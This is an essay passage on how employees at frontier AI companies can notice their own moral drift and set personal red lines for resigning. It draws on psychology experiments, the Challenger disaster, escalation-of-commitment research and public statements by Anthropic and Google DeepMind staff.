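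As people lied repeatedly, brain scans showed a weakening response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and larger drops predicted bigger lies the next time. Garrett and colleagues think people lie more because lying feels less bad each time. Similarly, an employee who was very worried about the first launch they disagreed with might be much less worried by the fifth, even if they had heard no good argument for changing their mind.

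Dan Ariely, one of the 2016 paper's four authors, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty pledges that its journal retracted. Somebody appears to have fabricated car-mileage data in the 2012 paper, and Data Colada's *Clusterfake* found signs of a separate fraud in another of its experiments, which Gino had handled. Ariely has denied fabricating anything. Because these problems concern other data, they are a reason to want an independent replication of the 2016 result, but not to reject it.

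A sensible starting guess is that the cheating experiments and the jar experiment each have even odds of replicating. When researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, they got a statistically significant result in the original direction for about 49 percent of the papers.

### People also jump, and some turn back

In four experiments, Köbis and colleagues (2017) found that participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they reached it step by step. In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs presents this as a challenge to the common belief that people lose their moral compass gradually.

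This finding is hard to reconcile with Welsh and colleagues' result, since both teams studied people's own misconduct. Perhaps people need only one excuse for a single large act, while a series of smaller ones gives them several chances to stop. Which effect is stronger may depend on things like whether the small steps feel like misconduct at all.

If Köbis and colleagues are right, an insider shouldn't assume that a sudden, obvious violation would make them leave. Google's Pentagon deal was a single large, public event, yet only a handful of people are known to have resigned over it. Those who stayed didn't necessarily accept the deal.

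*Crimes and misdemeanors*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the evidence for a slippery slope as mixed, because some people behave better after a lapse. Yet Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro found in *On the Highway to Hell* that people expect someone who has done something immoral to behave worse in the future than in the past. That expectation would make stories about gradual corruption sound convincing whether or not they were typical.

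### From pennies to a career

In Gino and Bazerman's first study, participants earned 56 cents for approving a $14 estimate but faced a one in ten chance of a $5 fine, so they gained about 6 cents on average by being dishonest. Most participants were students, and nobody got hurt. By contrast, a researcher at an AI company may have millions of dollars in equity and believe that lives depend on the work.

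This difference could make drift more likely or less likely. People with more money at stake have a stronger motive to find excuses. But people also think harder about decisions that matter, and safety researchers chose their field because they care about the danger. They can also talk to colleagues, who may challenge a bad excuse or supply a more convincing one.

Time is an even bigger difference. The experiments last about an hour, while an insider has years to get used to things, and also years to notice and reconsider. The experiments make it plausible that drift happens, and they suggest signs to look for, such as a standard that moves when incidents become common. But an insider at Anthropic can't use the experiments, including the 50 and 30 percent figures from a cheating experiment, to estimate their own chance of drifting.

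### The Challenger launch

Drift can also happen among experts when lives are at stake. The best-known account is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped.

The engineers' design assumed that hot gas wouldn't damage the rings. They found damage on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, analysed it, concluded that the safety margin was large enough and carried on flying. When damage appeared again, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. The evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

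Vaughan calls this the **normalisation of deviance**. A group comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal because each one resembles the last and nothing terrible has followed. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the previous ones. She rejects the view that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. An employee looking for bad intent or a broken rule wouldn't have found either.

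Every safe flight gave the engineers some reason to think the O-rings were good enough, but this evidence was weaker than it probably felt. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last one without an accident.

AI companies can point to similar records. But a company that launches three or four frontier models a year would need six to eight years to reach 24 launches, and the later models would be far more capable than the earlier ones. A record of many launches without disaster is therefore a poor reason for an insider to relax.

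Vaughan chose her case because it ended in disaster. Other organisations may have been right to accept departures from their original standards, since engineers often set the first standard before they know much. Her study shows how drift can happen inside an organisation full of competent people, but one case can't show how often it ends badly.

### Does an AI company change the people who join it?

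Holly Elmore, an activist who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that nobody should work at the frontier companies, partly because the job changes people's judgement. In her view, they join expecting to influence the company, but it gradually changes how they think without their noticing.

One person who replied to her was unsure about the advice but thought it rested on ideas worth testing. One was that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their beliefs. Another was that people overestimate how much they influence others and underestimate how much others influence them. Almost everyone may think they influence others more than others influence them, but across a whole group the two amounts must be equal.

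Some people, such as a founder or chief scientist, might still influence the company more than it influences them. But a new researcher is one person among hundreds or thousands, hears the company's arguments every day and has few chances to make their own. For most people who join, Elmore's expectation seems more likely to be right.

The reply asked how someone could plan to check objectively whether they are being influenced, and acknowledged that there might be no good way to do it. It also suggested protections such as publicly committing to red and yellow lines. Another reader objected that Elmore's advice was overstated and likely to do harm, and that she should have given people information to reach their own conclusion instead of pushing them towards one.

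The evidence from insiders is inconclusive. Over three years, Jacob Coxon became more willing to leave, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned about the danger. If working at an AI company steadily dulled people's fears, its longest-serving staff should be among the calmest. But senior employees may have started out more worried, or may know more. People can also remain frightened while accepting things they would once have refused, so asking them how worried they are wouldn't reveal this kind of drift.

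The resignations can't show how common drift is either, because anyone who drifted far enough to feel comfortable wouldn't have resigned.

### Has the person changed, or has the evidence?

Someone who changes their mind hasn't necessarily drifted. When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, an employee who accepted the change might have been persuaded by the company's reasons or might have got used to the idea, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

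Probability theory can provide a partial check on drift. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her company is reckless. She also thinks a responsible company would have a 60 percent chance of delaying at least one launch over safety in the coming year, and a reckless one a 30 percent chance. Her estimate that the company is reckless should fall to about 18 percent if it delays a launch over safety that year, and rise to about 43 percent if it doesn't.

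Now suppose the company delays a launch, and a year later she puts the chance that it is reckless at 5 percent. The delay alone can't explain the drop from 30 percent. That would take evidence about eight times as likely to come from a responsible company as from a reckless one, and the delay was only twice as likely. Either she has learned something else, which she should be able to name, or she has drifted.

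Her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the 30 percent she started with. Honest updating always works this way, so a person can't expect in advance that new evidence will, on average, reassure them. If she already expects another year at the company to make her more comfortable no matter what the company does, she is predicting her own drift.

The same test is harder to apply to a whole workforce. The more worried employees are more likely to leave, so those who remain will look calmer each year even if nobody has changed their mind.

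The check also covers only beliefs, and what a person is willing to accept can change even when their beliefs don't. Levari and colleagues' ethics-board task could be adapted to measure that. On joining, an employee could write down how they would respond to twenty invented incidents, such as a team skipping two of six safety tests to meet a launch date. A year later, they would judge the same incidents again, mixed in with new ones, without looking at their old answers. If they now accepted something they had refused before, they would have to name the fact that changed their mind.

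A clever person can usually find a new fact to justify accepting what they once would have refused, so someone with no stake in the company should judge whether that fact is a good enough reason. It would also help to ask employees about some incidents with the company's name changed to a competitor's. If an employee excuses two skipped tests at their own company but condemns them at a competitor, their leniency probably doesn't come from anything they learned about testing.

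Timing is another clue. If someone's opinion of military contracts softens after they read a contract's terms, the terms may have persuaded them, but self-justification is more likely if the change comes a month after they were assigned to work on one.

Former employees can help identify drift, but they aren't neutral judges of it. Shaya Zarkesh's change of view after leaving Anthropic fits the idea that people can't easily see drift from inside. But someone who has given up a well-paid job also has a reason to justify that decision, and may come to remember the company as worse than it seemed at the time. Notes a person made while working there are better evidence of what they thought than their memory after leaving.

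## Do limits set in advance make people quit in time?

An insider can learn from old notes that their standards have moved, but they still have to act on it. In theory, a red line helps with both noticing and acting, because the insider has already decided what to look for and what to do about it. No known experiment tests this on staff at AI companies. Researchers would have to ask a random half of a large group of employees to set red lines, then wait, perhaps for years, for the companies to cross some of them. The closest evidence comes from people who set limits on smaller commitments, such as an investment or a product launch.

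Limits set in advance are a remedy for **escalation of commitment**, the tendency to keep putting money, time or effort into something that is failing. One cause is that people want to justify what they have already put in, as an insider might after telling friends for three years that their employer is the responsible one. Brockner (1982) concluded from experiments that economic considerations influence people more early in such a situation, and that saving face influences them more later. Someone who sets a red line when they join a company may therefore think mostly about the salary they would lose, and not foresee how hard it will be to admit a mistake in front of colleagues.

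### Targets and stopping rules

In 1979, Brockner, Shaw and Rubin compared limits that people set publicly with limits they set privately. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) lists this distinction among the factors that affect how far people escalate their commitment. Another is whether their investment continues by default or they have to act each time to continue it. A job continues by default, so an employee can stay for years without ever deciding to.

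Simonson and Staw (1992) compared six ways of reducing escalation. In one, people wrote down minimum targets before they started and agreed to change course if they missed them, which is close to a red line. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, reports that this was one of three techniques that made people invest less after bad news. The other two were making people less worried about having to justify themselves and telling them that others would judge how they made the decision. Telling people that others would judge the outcome made them more committed. Having people list the advantages and disadvantages of each option didn't seem to help.

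FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed in 2021 to reproduce the two effects of telling people how others would judge them. They first copied the original procedure as closely as they could, then tried a stronger version. They didn't retest the effect of minimum targets, which hasn't been contradicted but was reported in the same paper as the two effects they couldn't reproduce.

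It also conflicts with controlled experiments on more experienced people. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding and colleagues (1997) had senior executives decide whether to abandon a failing new product. Executives who committed themselves at launch to a stopping rule of their own were hardly better at quitting. A rule from a well-informed outside source did help, as did separating the decision to stop from the original decision to invest.

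Boulding and colleagues think the executives' own rules failed because an accurate stopping rule is hard to define in a complex environment. The executives also distorted new information to make the product look more successful than it was. Both problems are likely to be worse at an AI company. The executives had sales figures to judge by, whereas an insider may have to decide whether a safety test was thorough enough, and may want to believe that it was. Executives who believed they could control the uncertainties also kept backing the product. Many safety researchers similarly stay because they hope to influence what their company does.

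Better information didn't help the executives much, but it seemed to help students more in a study by Pala and colleagues. Each student could put up to €1 million into a supermarket's discounting strategy, and then learned that it was doing badly. Students who received no help put in about €624,000 the second time. Those who saw a diagram of how the main factors in the business affected one another put in about €433,000. Those who saw only a list of the factors put in about €489,000, though the evidence that the list helped was weak. An insider might gain something from a list of things to watch, even without deciding what would make them leave. Pala and colleagues also object that a fixed stopping condition discourages people from working out why something is failing.

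### If-then plans

A red line has the form of an if-then plan, which psychologists call an **implementation intention** and have studied extensively in other settings. Such a plan specifies a situation and a response to it, as in "if X happens, I will do Y", while an ordinary goal specifies only a result, such as working for a responsible company.

According to the theory, thinking about a situation in advance keeps it active in memory, so the person is more likely to notice it when it arrives. Because they have already linked a response to it, they can then act without weighing the question again. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe an experiment in which people better recalled opportunities to reach a goal if they had named them in if-then plans. For an insider, such a plan would help with noticing that the company has crossed a line, and then with leaving.

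In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. On average, people with if-then plans did 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. Some of the same researchers later combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. An effect of 0.27 means the average person with a plan does better than about 61 percent of people without one. The effects were larger when people put the plan in if-then form, rehearsed it and strongly wanted to reach the goal.

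Most of these plans were for pursuing a goal, but a red line is a plan for giving one up. To test that case, Henderson and colleagues recruited 183 people at the University of Hamburg for what seemed to be a general knowledge test. Participants first chose one of three strategies, such as seeing one or three questions per screen, and explained their choice in writing, which is known to make people reluctant to change. Some then repeated to themselves that they would work only with the best strategy. Others also made an if-then plan to respond to disappointing feedback, either by switching strategies or by thinking about how theirs had been going.

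Participants answered ten screens of questions. On the next ten, the computer showed each of them either a run of successes or a run of failures. It then told everyone that they had done rather poorly on the first ten, and offered a button for changing strategy. The researchers had invented all the feedback, and the strategies made no real difference.

| What participants repeated beforehand | Switched after a bad run | Switched after a good run |
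|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| The goal of using the best strategy | 39% | 36% |
| The goal and a plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| The goal and a plan to think it over | 70% | 35% |

The goal on its own made almost no difference. An insider who resolves to stay only while the company behaves responsibly has set this kind of goal, and shouldn't expect it to help much. A plan to switch raised the odds of switching to about 2.5 times those of people who had repeated nothing. But each figure in the table is based on 22 to 24 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. More than four in ten of those who had planned to switch kept their strategy, although they had made the plan minutes earlier and only had to click a button.

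In a pilot study, people with a plan to switch were more likely to change strategy but no more dissatisfied with the one they had. This suggests that a plan can work even for someone who doesn't feel that much is wrong, which is encouraging for anyone worried about drift. However, they would still need to recognise when the plan applied, and in these experiments the computer told them.

The plan to think things over works like a yellow line. It led people to quit after a bad run and let them stay after a good one. Doerflinger (2017) argues in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* that such a plan is useful because the most important information may emerge only in the critical situation. An insider can't know today how the company will explain a launch two years from now.

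Thinking things over takes time, though. In a second experiment, Henderson and colleagues asked 48 people in New York to imagine that their chosen way of commuting kept making them late for work, and then to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to change it. Without a time limit, people with either kind of plan averaged about 4.5. With 5.5 seconds to answer, those who had planned to switch averaged 6.7, and those who had planned to think averaged 4.1. Hardly anyone has to resign within seconds, but the Pentagon gave Anthropic only two days in February 2026, and an employee with just a yellow line might have spent both days thinking.

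### Automatic orders and reminders

Investors often sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. Selling at a loss means admitting a mistake, so it is one of the closer parallels to leaving a company one chose to join.

In *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) let some investors in a laboratory experiment set orders that automatically sold an asset once its price reached a limit. Other investors only got a reminder of their selling plan when the price hit the limit, and had to sell for themselves. The automatic orders significantly reduced the disposition effect, but the reminders didn't. In a 2015 draft, Fischbacher and colleagues report that investors with automatic orders sold more of their losing assets, which people find hardest to sell, and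 about the same share of their winning ones.

A red line resembles the reminder because the insider still has to carry out the resignation. Reminders may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect, but the result is still the most discouraging one for red lines. It is also hard to reconcile with the Hamburg experiment, in which people who had to act for themselves often did. One possible explanation is that people lose nothing by changing strategy on a test, whereas selling a losing asset, which is closer to resigning, turns a paper loss into a real one.

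An insider could try to make quitting partly automatic by giving a friend a signed resignation letter to send if the company crosses a red line. This would be less automatic than a stop-loss order, which needs only a price, because the friend would have to judge what the company had done, probably from what the insider told them. The insider could also ask for the letter back.

### Quitting too soon

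Fixed limits can also make people stop when they should continue. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposes that people set mental budgets, track their spending, and stop when they reach the limit. Suppose someone has spent all of a $300 budget for restoring an old bicycle, and one more part, which costs $50, would make the bicycle worth $200. They should buy the part, because the $300 is gone either way, but they will stop if they keep to the budget.

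Heath found support for this in a laboratory study with real money. According to Fennema (2008), undergraduates sometimes stopped investing even when the future benefits were greater than the future costs. Similarly, in the Hamburg experiment, people with a plan to switch were as likely to drop their strategy after nine successes in ten as after one, although a run of successes was a good reason to keep it.

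Suppose an insider decides to leave if the company ever launches a model before outside evaluators have finished testing it. The company does so once, after the evaluators lose a week to a computer failure, and then delays its next two launches until testing is complete. An insider who followed the rule strictly would have left before seeing those delays. An insider can rarely take back a public resignation, whereas someone who drops a test strategy too early can return to it.

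It can be hard to tell whether a red line would have made someone quit too soon, as Alex Turner's case shows. If he had decided in advance to leave Google DeepMind once Google dropped its ban on weapons work, he would have left in February 2025, a year before the campaign that gave him a detailed record but won no binding terms.

### From a test strategy to a career

The experiments differ most from an insider's situation in their timescale and stakes. The Hamburg test had 20 screens of about 20 seconds each, so participants reached the critical moment within minutes of making their plan. An insider may reach it years later, when they have half forgotten the line they set. As in the experiments on drift, participants also had far less at stake than an insider does. Plans work better for people who strongly want the goal, but an insider may strongly want both to leave and to stay, and the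 reviews of if-then plans don't show which desire would prevail.

There is a little more evidence on ambiguity. In a laboratory experiment published in 1999, people repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. When the results turned bad, those who had earlier received ambiguous feedback put in more money, and those who had received clear feedback didn't. Giving people a standard for judging the feedback reduced the escalation. An insider who sets a standard early may therefore be better placed to quit in time than one who interprets each incident as it comes. The executives' failure with their own rules suggests that the standard has to be a good one, and people who resign once or twice in a career get little practice at setting it.

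The most favourable results also come from a fairly small group of researchers. Gollwitzer did much to develop the idea of if-then plans, and he co-wrote both large reviews and the Hamburg study.

Even taken at face value, the Hamburg result suggests that a red line would help an insider less than the earlier comparison of leaving with waiting assumed. That comparison used invented numbers in which a red line raised the chance of follow-through from 0.6 to 0.9. If a red line multiplied the odds of leaving by about 2.5, as the plan to switch did, the chance would rise only to about 0.79. Waiting would then be worth about 41 points and leaving at once 40, a difference too small to decide between them.

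So there is moderate evidence that a specific red line works better than a general intention to leave if things get bad, but only weak evidence that it will make someone resign when it is crossed. Writing one is still worthwhile for a person who is going to stay anyway, since it takes an afternoon and even a small improvement in follow-through matters when the stakes are high. But the evidence is too weak for a red line to justify staying if the person would otherwise leave now.

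## How should a personal red line be written, and who should know it?

Few insiders have published their red lines. In an online discussion, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave a sample of what would make him quit, though he isn't comfortable publishing the full list or its exact wording. He says he wrote some of his lines down before joining the company in 2021 and added others as new subjects came up.

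He calls some of his lines hard, meaning he will leave if a particular event happens. Others are soft and depend on his best judgement. A soft line is still a red line because he has decided to leave if the company crosses it, whereas a yellow line would only require him to reconsider.

His sample mentions Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and Long-Term Benefit Trust. The RSP sets the company's rules for testing its models and guarding against their dangers. The Trust has up to five trustees, who can appoint a majority of the company's board. The table below splits his item about the RSP in two.

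| He would leave if | What an outsider could check | What rests on his judgement |
|---|---|---|
| He thought Anthropic was bad for the world on balance | Nothing | All of it |
| Anthropic abolished the Trust without a good replacement | Whether the Trust still exists | Whether a replacement is good |
| Anthropic severely or wilfully violated the RSP | Departures from the text that become public | Whether they were severe or wilful |
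| Anthropic misled the public about the RSP | What the company told the public | Whether it was misleading, given what he knows from inside |
| He lost trust in the integrity of its leaders | Nothing | All of it |

Only the abolition of the Trust is an event an outsider could easily date. The two lines that rest entirely on his judgement are still useful, because they cover dangers nobody thought to list. But they offer little protection against drift, because someone who has drifted could still notice that the Trust had gone but would probably think the company is good for the world.

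Hatfield-Dodds also committed not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. People can't easily tell whether they are keeping such a promise. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith's post about joining the company, an Anthropic employee wrote that their shares had almost no effect on their judgement. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted the point and named influences they considered stronger, including their social circle, a stable high-status job and the appeal of being in the know. Anyone copying Hatfield-Dodds's rule could add these to the reasons that don't count.

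### What makes a line usable?

One reader of the list asked whether "severe or willful" applied only to violating the RSP or also to misleading the public about it. If it applied to both, a careless misstatement wouldn't be enough to make Hatfield-Dodds leave. The reader believed that Anthropic had already let a convenient misconception about the policy stand, so the answer might have mattered immediately. Questions like this are much easier to settle before anyone has a reason to prefer one answer.

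Narrower wording helps. Hatfield-Dodds later gave examples of serious violations, including retaliating against someone who reports that the company isn't complying with the policy, and redacting too much from the risk reports it sends to external reviewers. But many employees would never see an unredacted report, so they couldn't tell whether the company had removed too much. A red line is only useful to someone who will find out that the company has crossed it. Alex Turner, for example, learned about Google's Pentagon deal only from a group chat. An insider choosing a line should ask how and when they would learn of the event, and should choose a different one if they would be relying on a colleague on another team who might mention it.

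The event should also have a date. People usually lose trust in their managers over months, so there is never a particular day when they have to act.

A red line should also be worded so that it's hard to argue it hasn't been crossed. In 2018, Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. After the Pentagon deal, a signatory at Google could argue that selling AI without a binding ban on such weapons isn't supporting them. Turner thinks it plainly is, but the pledge doesn't define "support". A promise not to work for a company that supplies AI to a military without a binding ban on these weapons would have left less room for argument.

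### Rewriting a vague line

Suppose a safety researcher has written "I will leave if the company becomes reckless." Her first task is to decide what she is afraid of. Say it is that the company will release a dangerous model before anyone independent has checked it. The company's published policy promises outside testing before each major release, and the evaluators currently get six weeks. She might replace her sentence with these:

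| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Red line | I will resign within 30 days if the company releases a flagship model before the outside evaluators have finished testing it, unless they agreed to this in writing beforehand. |
| Yellow line | I will meet my friend within two weeks to discuss leaving if the evaluators get less than four weeks, or if the company drops outside testing from its policy. |
| Tripwire | On launch day I will compare the release date with the date on which the evaluators say they finished. If they have published no date after 14 days, I will act as if the company has crossed the red line. |
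| Review | I will reread this on 1 March and 1 September. I may loosen it only on those days, and the change takes effect three months later. |

Removing the word "reckless" removes most of the room for argument. The exception covers cases such as a computer failure that delays the evaluators by a week. If the evaluators are content for the launch to go ahead, she stays. She wrote this exception when nobody was asking her to make one. The 30 days give her time to check the facts, see a lawyer and decide what to say.

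Her red line refers to the testing itself, not the policy, because a company can remove a promise without breaking it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. If her company stopped promising outside tests, that would only cross a yellow line, since it might have found something better. But releasing an untested model would still cross her red line.

Treating a missing date as crossing the red line is harsh, so she could make it a yellow line instead. But she needs some rule for missing information, or she could wait for it indefinitely.

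She can also test the wording against past launches. If the company releases a flagship model every three and a half months, she will have about seven launches to check from the past two years. If three of them would have crossed her red line, the company is already reckless by her own standard, and she should ask why she is still there. If none would have crossed it, even a launch that alarmed her, the wording misses what she is afraid of.

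### What if the company stops just short?

The economist Thomas Schelling explained **salami tactics**, or getting one's way in steps too small to provoke resistance, with a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade, and no single step seems worth a quarrel.

Google moved into military work in similar steps, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Its 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue. It later dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance. It then reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon's unclassified work and removed some restrictions on its models before signing the classified deal. An employee who compared that deal only with the previous step might have seen little more than the same terms applied to a more secret network.

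Google could have done this without planning to, by taking one convenient step after another. A company is unlikely to know where one researcher's red line is, let alone aim to stay just short of it.

The remedy is to measure from a fixed point. Suppose the company in the example cuts the evaluators' six weeks of testing by one week at every launch. The first five cuts wouldn't cross a line against losing more than half the testing time at once, yet they would leave the evaluators only one week. The researcher's yellow line is fixed at four weeks, regardless of the time allowed at the previous launch, so the third cut would cross it, after about ten months.

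The company might then keep testing at four weeks and cut something else. She could guard against this by setting yellow lines on several subjects and treating three crossings within a year as a red line. Three is arbitrary, but she would be choosing it before she has a reason to want a higher number.

Hatfield-Dodds's line about the Trust has a related weakness. It covers abolition, but a trust can stop mattering while it still exists. A critic in the same discussion argued that the Trust had strong legal powers but seemed to use them little, and had been slow to appoint board members. Hatfield-Dodds disagreed, pointing out that Anthropic consults the Trust on changes to the RSP and gives it reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. A line that Anthropic would cross by withholding those reports would cover a Trust that exists but no longer matters.

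### Are new capabilities good red lines?

*Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, an essay from early 2026, argues that red lines set at something an AI can do keep failing. Such lines may seem more natural, since the danger comes from what an AI can do. But according to the essay, people expect everyone to notice when a dangerous capability arrives and then change course, and instead companies release the model and people argue about definitions.

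One of the essay's examples is self-replication, where an AI copies itself, sets up the computers it needs and keeps running without anyone intending it to. When people on the forum LessWrong debated whether frontier systems had crossed this line, they soon turned to what should count as replication and neglected what anyone should do differently. One reader of the essay suggested that this happened because there is no obvious place to draw the line. AI improves through many small steps and is much better at some tasks than others, so there is a long stretch between doing well on a test and posing a serious danger.

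Tests can also stop being informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", so they no longer helped rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. According to another reader of the essay, who claims no expertise, the company then asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level worker there within three months. Eleven said no, and five said yes or probably. The company then questioned only those five again. An employee who had planned to resign once a model could replace a junior colleague would have been relying partly on the results of those second interviews.

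Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines the essay cites, replied that a line should concern what people do, such as how much computing power they use for training or which safety tests they require. The essay's author thinks lines must be enforced, and that each line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. An employee can't force the company to do anything, but she can enforce her own line by leaving.

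Red lines about conduct can also miss dangers, because a company can do everything it promised and still release a dangerous model. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who was asked at what level of capability a company should stop. Speaking only for himself, he declined to name a test result. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it aimed to. If nobody knew the AI's aims, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve.

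An insider can combine capability and conduct in a similar way. For example, she could decide to leave if the company admits that its tests can't rule out a dangerous capability and then releases the model without an outside review. Anthropic's admission of this kind about Opus 4.6 was public and dated. With a line like this, she can know whether to act before anyone settles what the model can do.

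### Will the line be in the wrong place?

Hassabis told his biographer that it isn't realistic to create bright-line principles years ahead, "because you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He was discussing a safety charter for DeepMind, but employees face the same problem. For example, Hatfield-Dodds couldn't have written a red line about the RSP before the subject came up.

Hassabis said in an interview that Google's fundamental principle is that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner objects that this isn't a principle at all. He thinks people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and nobody can violate a promise to decide when the time comes. He notes that Google's list of forbidden applications led it to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. A promise to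 weigh benefits and harms would have left it free to go ahead.

Hassabis also doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that a leader with a say in the company's decisions would face the same crisis while having shares in the company, friends there and a self-image tied to it. The same is true of an insider who relies on judging each event as it comes.

Hassabis worries about refusing the wrong thing, while Turner worries about failing to refuse when one should. An insider can reduce both risks by letting herself change a line within limits. The researcher in the example may loosen hers only on two days a year, and the change takes effect three months later. This lets her correct the number if she learns in March that evaluators need less than four weeks of testing, but it stops her from loosening the line in the week of a launch because she would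 rather stay. She could let herself tighten a line at any time, since she is much less likely to do that as an excuse to stay.

Turner built similar protections into his proposal for Google. The company could dissolve the group that advised on military contracts, but only after giving notice and disclosing any unfixed problems the group had found. The standards could lapse if Congress passed substantial laws on the same uses. The researcher could likewise note that she will drop her red line if a law requires outside testing.

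Carlsmith's plan for his Anthropic shares is closer to what Hassabis recommends. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, keep thinking, talk to colleagues, friends and advisers, and give the shares up later if that seems right. This lets him respond to things he can't foresee. But he set no date for deciding, so he could put the question off for years without meaning to. He could add a date and still keep this flexibility.

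### Private, shared or published?

Someone who keeps a red line entirely private can change it without anyone knowing, and may later misremember what it was. But a manager who knows that a researcher will resign over a certain kind of launch might keep her away from such launches, making it harder for her to see whether the company had crossed her line.

Telling one friend about the red line takes little effort and prevents most quiet changes to it. The friend can keep a dated copy, ask about it on the review dates and say whether an event seems to count. The friend should have no stake in the company and should not have already decided that the employee ought to leave.

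Confidentiality limits how much a friend can help. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, has declined to comment on one matter because of Anthropic's confidentiality policy, which he says he endorses. A friend outside the company can't tell whether it has crossed a line that depends on secret test results. A colleague with access to the results can, but is under the same pressures as the person who set the line. This is another reason to choose tripwires based on events that will become public. If that isn't possible, the researcher could number her lines and tell her friend only the number of any line the company crosses. The friend could then ask why she is still there without learning what happened.

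Publishing a red line lets more people find problems with it. Hatfield-Dodds's readers noticed an ambiguous phrase and a way for the Trust to lose its influence while still existing, both of which a friend might have missed. Readers can also hold an author to a published line, as some tried to when Anthropic rewrote the RSP in 2026. If several employees published the same line, they would be close to making a joint threat to resign.

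Publishing a red line has drawbacks, however. Hatfield-Dodds says that loose paraphrases of his writing have caused him problems and strongly discourage him from engaging in public at all. Abandoning a published line is also worse than abandoning a private one. Turner argues that when people sign a pledge and then stay silently at a company that ignores it, everyone learns to take their next commitment less seriously. People who doubt they would follow through should probably not publish, especially since the experiments on public limits are too different from this situation to show that publishing would make them more likely to leave.

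For most insiders, it seems best to give one friend the whole list of red lines and publish only the ones triggered by public events. Outsiders can check whether those events have happened, and discussing them doesn't require revealing anything confidential.

### A statement every six months

In August 2026 a blogger described suggesting to an Anthropic capabilities researcher at a house party that staff at frontier companies should publicly state what would make them leave. The researcher predicted that people would just copy a standard statement that had no consequences.

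The blogger then proposed that employees post a short statement every six months, saying they had thought about the risks and benefits of working at the company and had decided to stay or leave. People could copy this too, but the blogger expected that most wouldn't claim to have reflected if they hadn't. As they talked, the idea became a private conversation every six months with somebody outside the company. The researcher worried that this would feel like an inquisition, so the blogger offered to hold it one to one, on whatever terms the researcher wanted. The researcher started to ask whether the blogger would want to discuss the big things in their own life twice a year, then stopped, apparently because the answer was obviously yes.

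The two parted without exchanging contact details, and the blogger thinks the conversations are unlikely to happen. The blogger admits to remembering the evening very poorly, and the researcher hasn't given their side. Readers can judge the arguments without knowing exactly who said what.

The researcher is right about vague statements. Anyone could sign a promise to leave if the company becomes reckless, and no reader could show that they had broken it. A red line about outside testing is harder to sign as a formality, because a reader can check after the next launch whether the signer kept to it.

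Unlike a red line, a regular statement requires an employee to decide on a set date, even if nothing has happened. At the current pace of launches, six months would usually include one or two new models, so the employee would have something to think about each time.

But a statement that gives only the decision won't reveal drift, since someone who has drifted can honestly report that they have reflected and want to stay. It might even make drift worse, because each public statement in favour of staying would give the employee another reason not to admit a mistake.

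The statement would be more useful if it reported on the lines as well as the decision. The researcher in the example might write that the company had launched two models since March, and that the evaluators had finished testing both before release. She would add that they had only three weeks to test the second model, that this crossed a yellow line, and that she decided to stay after discussing it with her friend. She would also repeat her red line word for word, so that anyone could compare it with the version from six months earlier.

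## What should happen when a line is crossed and staying still looks right?

Suppose the researcher's company releases its next flagship model ten days before the outside evaluators finish testing it. Her red line commits her to resigning within 30 days. But the evaluators then find nothing alarming, her manager apologises, and the company asks her to run a new testing team. She now believes she would do more good by staying. She may be right, but this may also be the kind of change of mind she set the line to prevent. People at Google and Anthropic faced versions of this question in 2026, over an old pledge at Google and a rewritten policy at Anthropic.

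### Did the Pentagon deal break the 2018 pledge?

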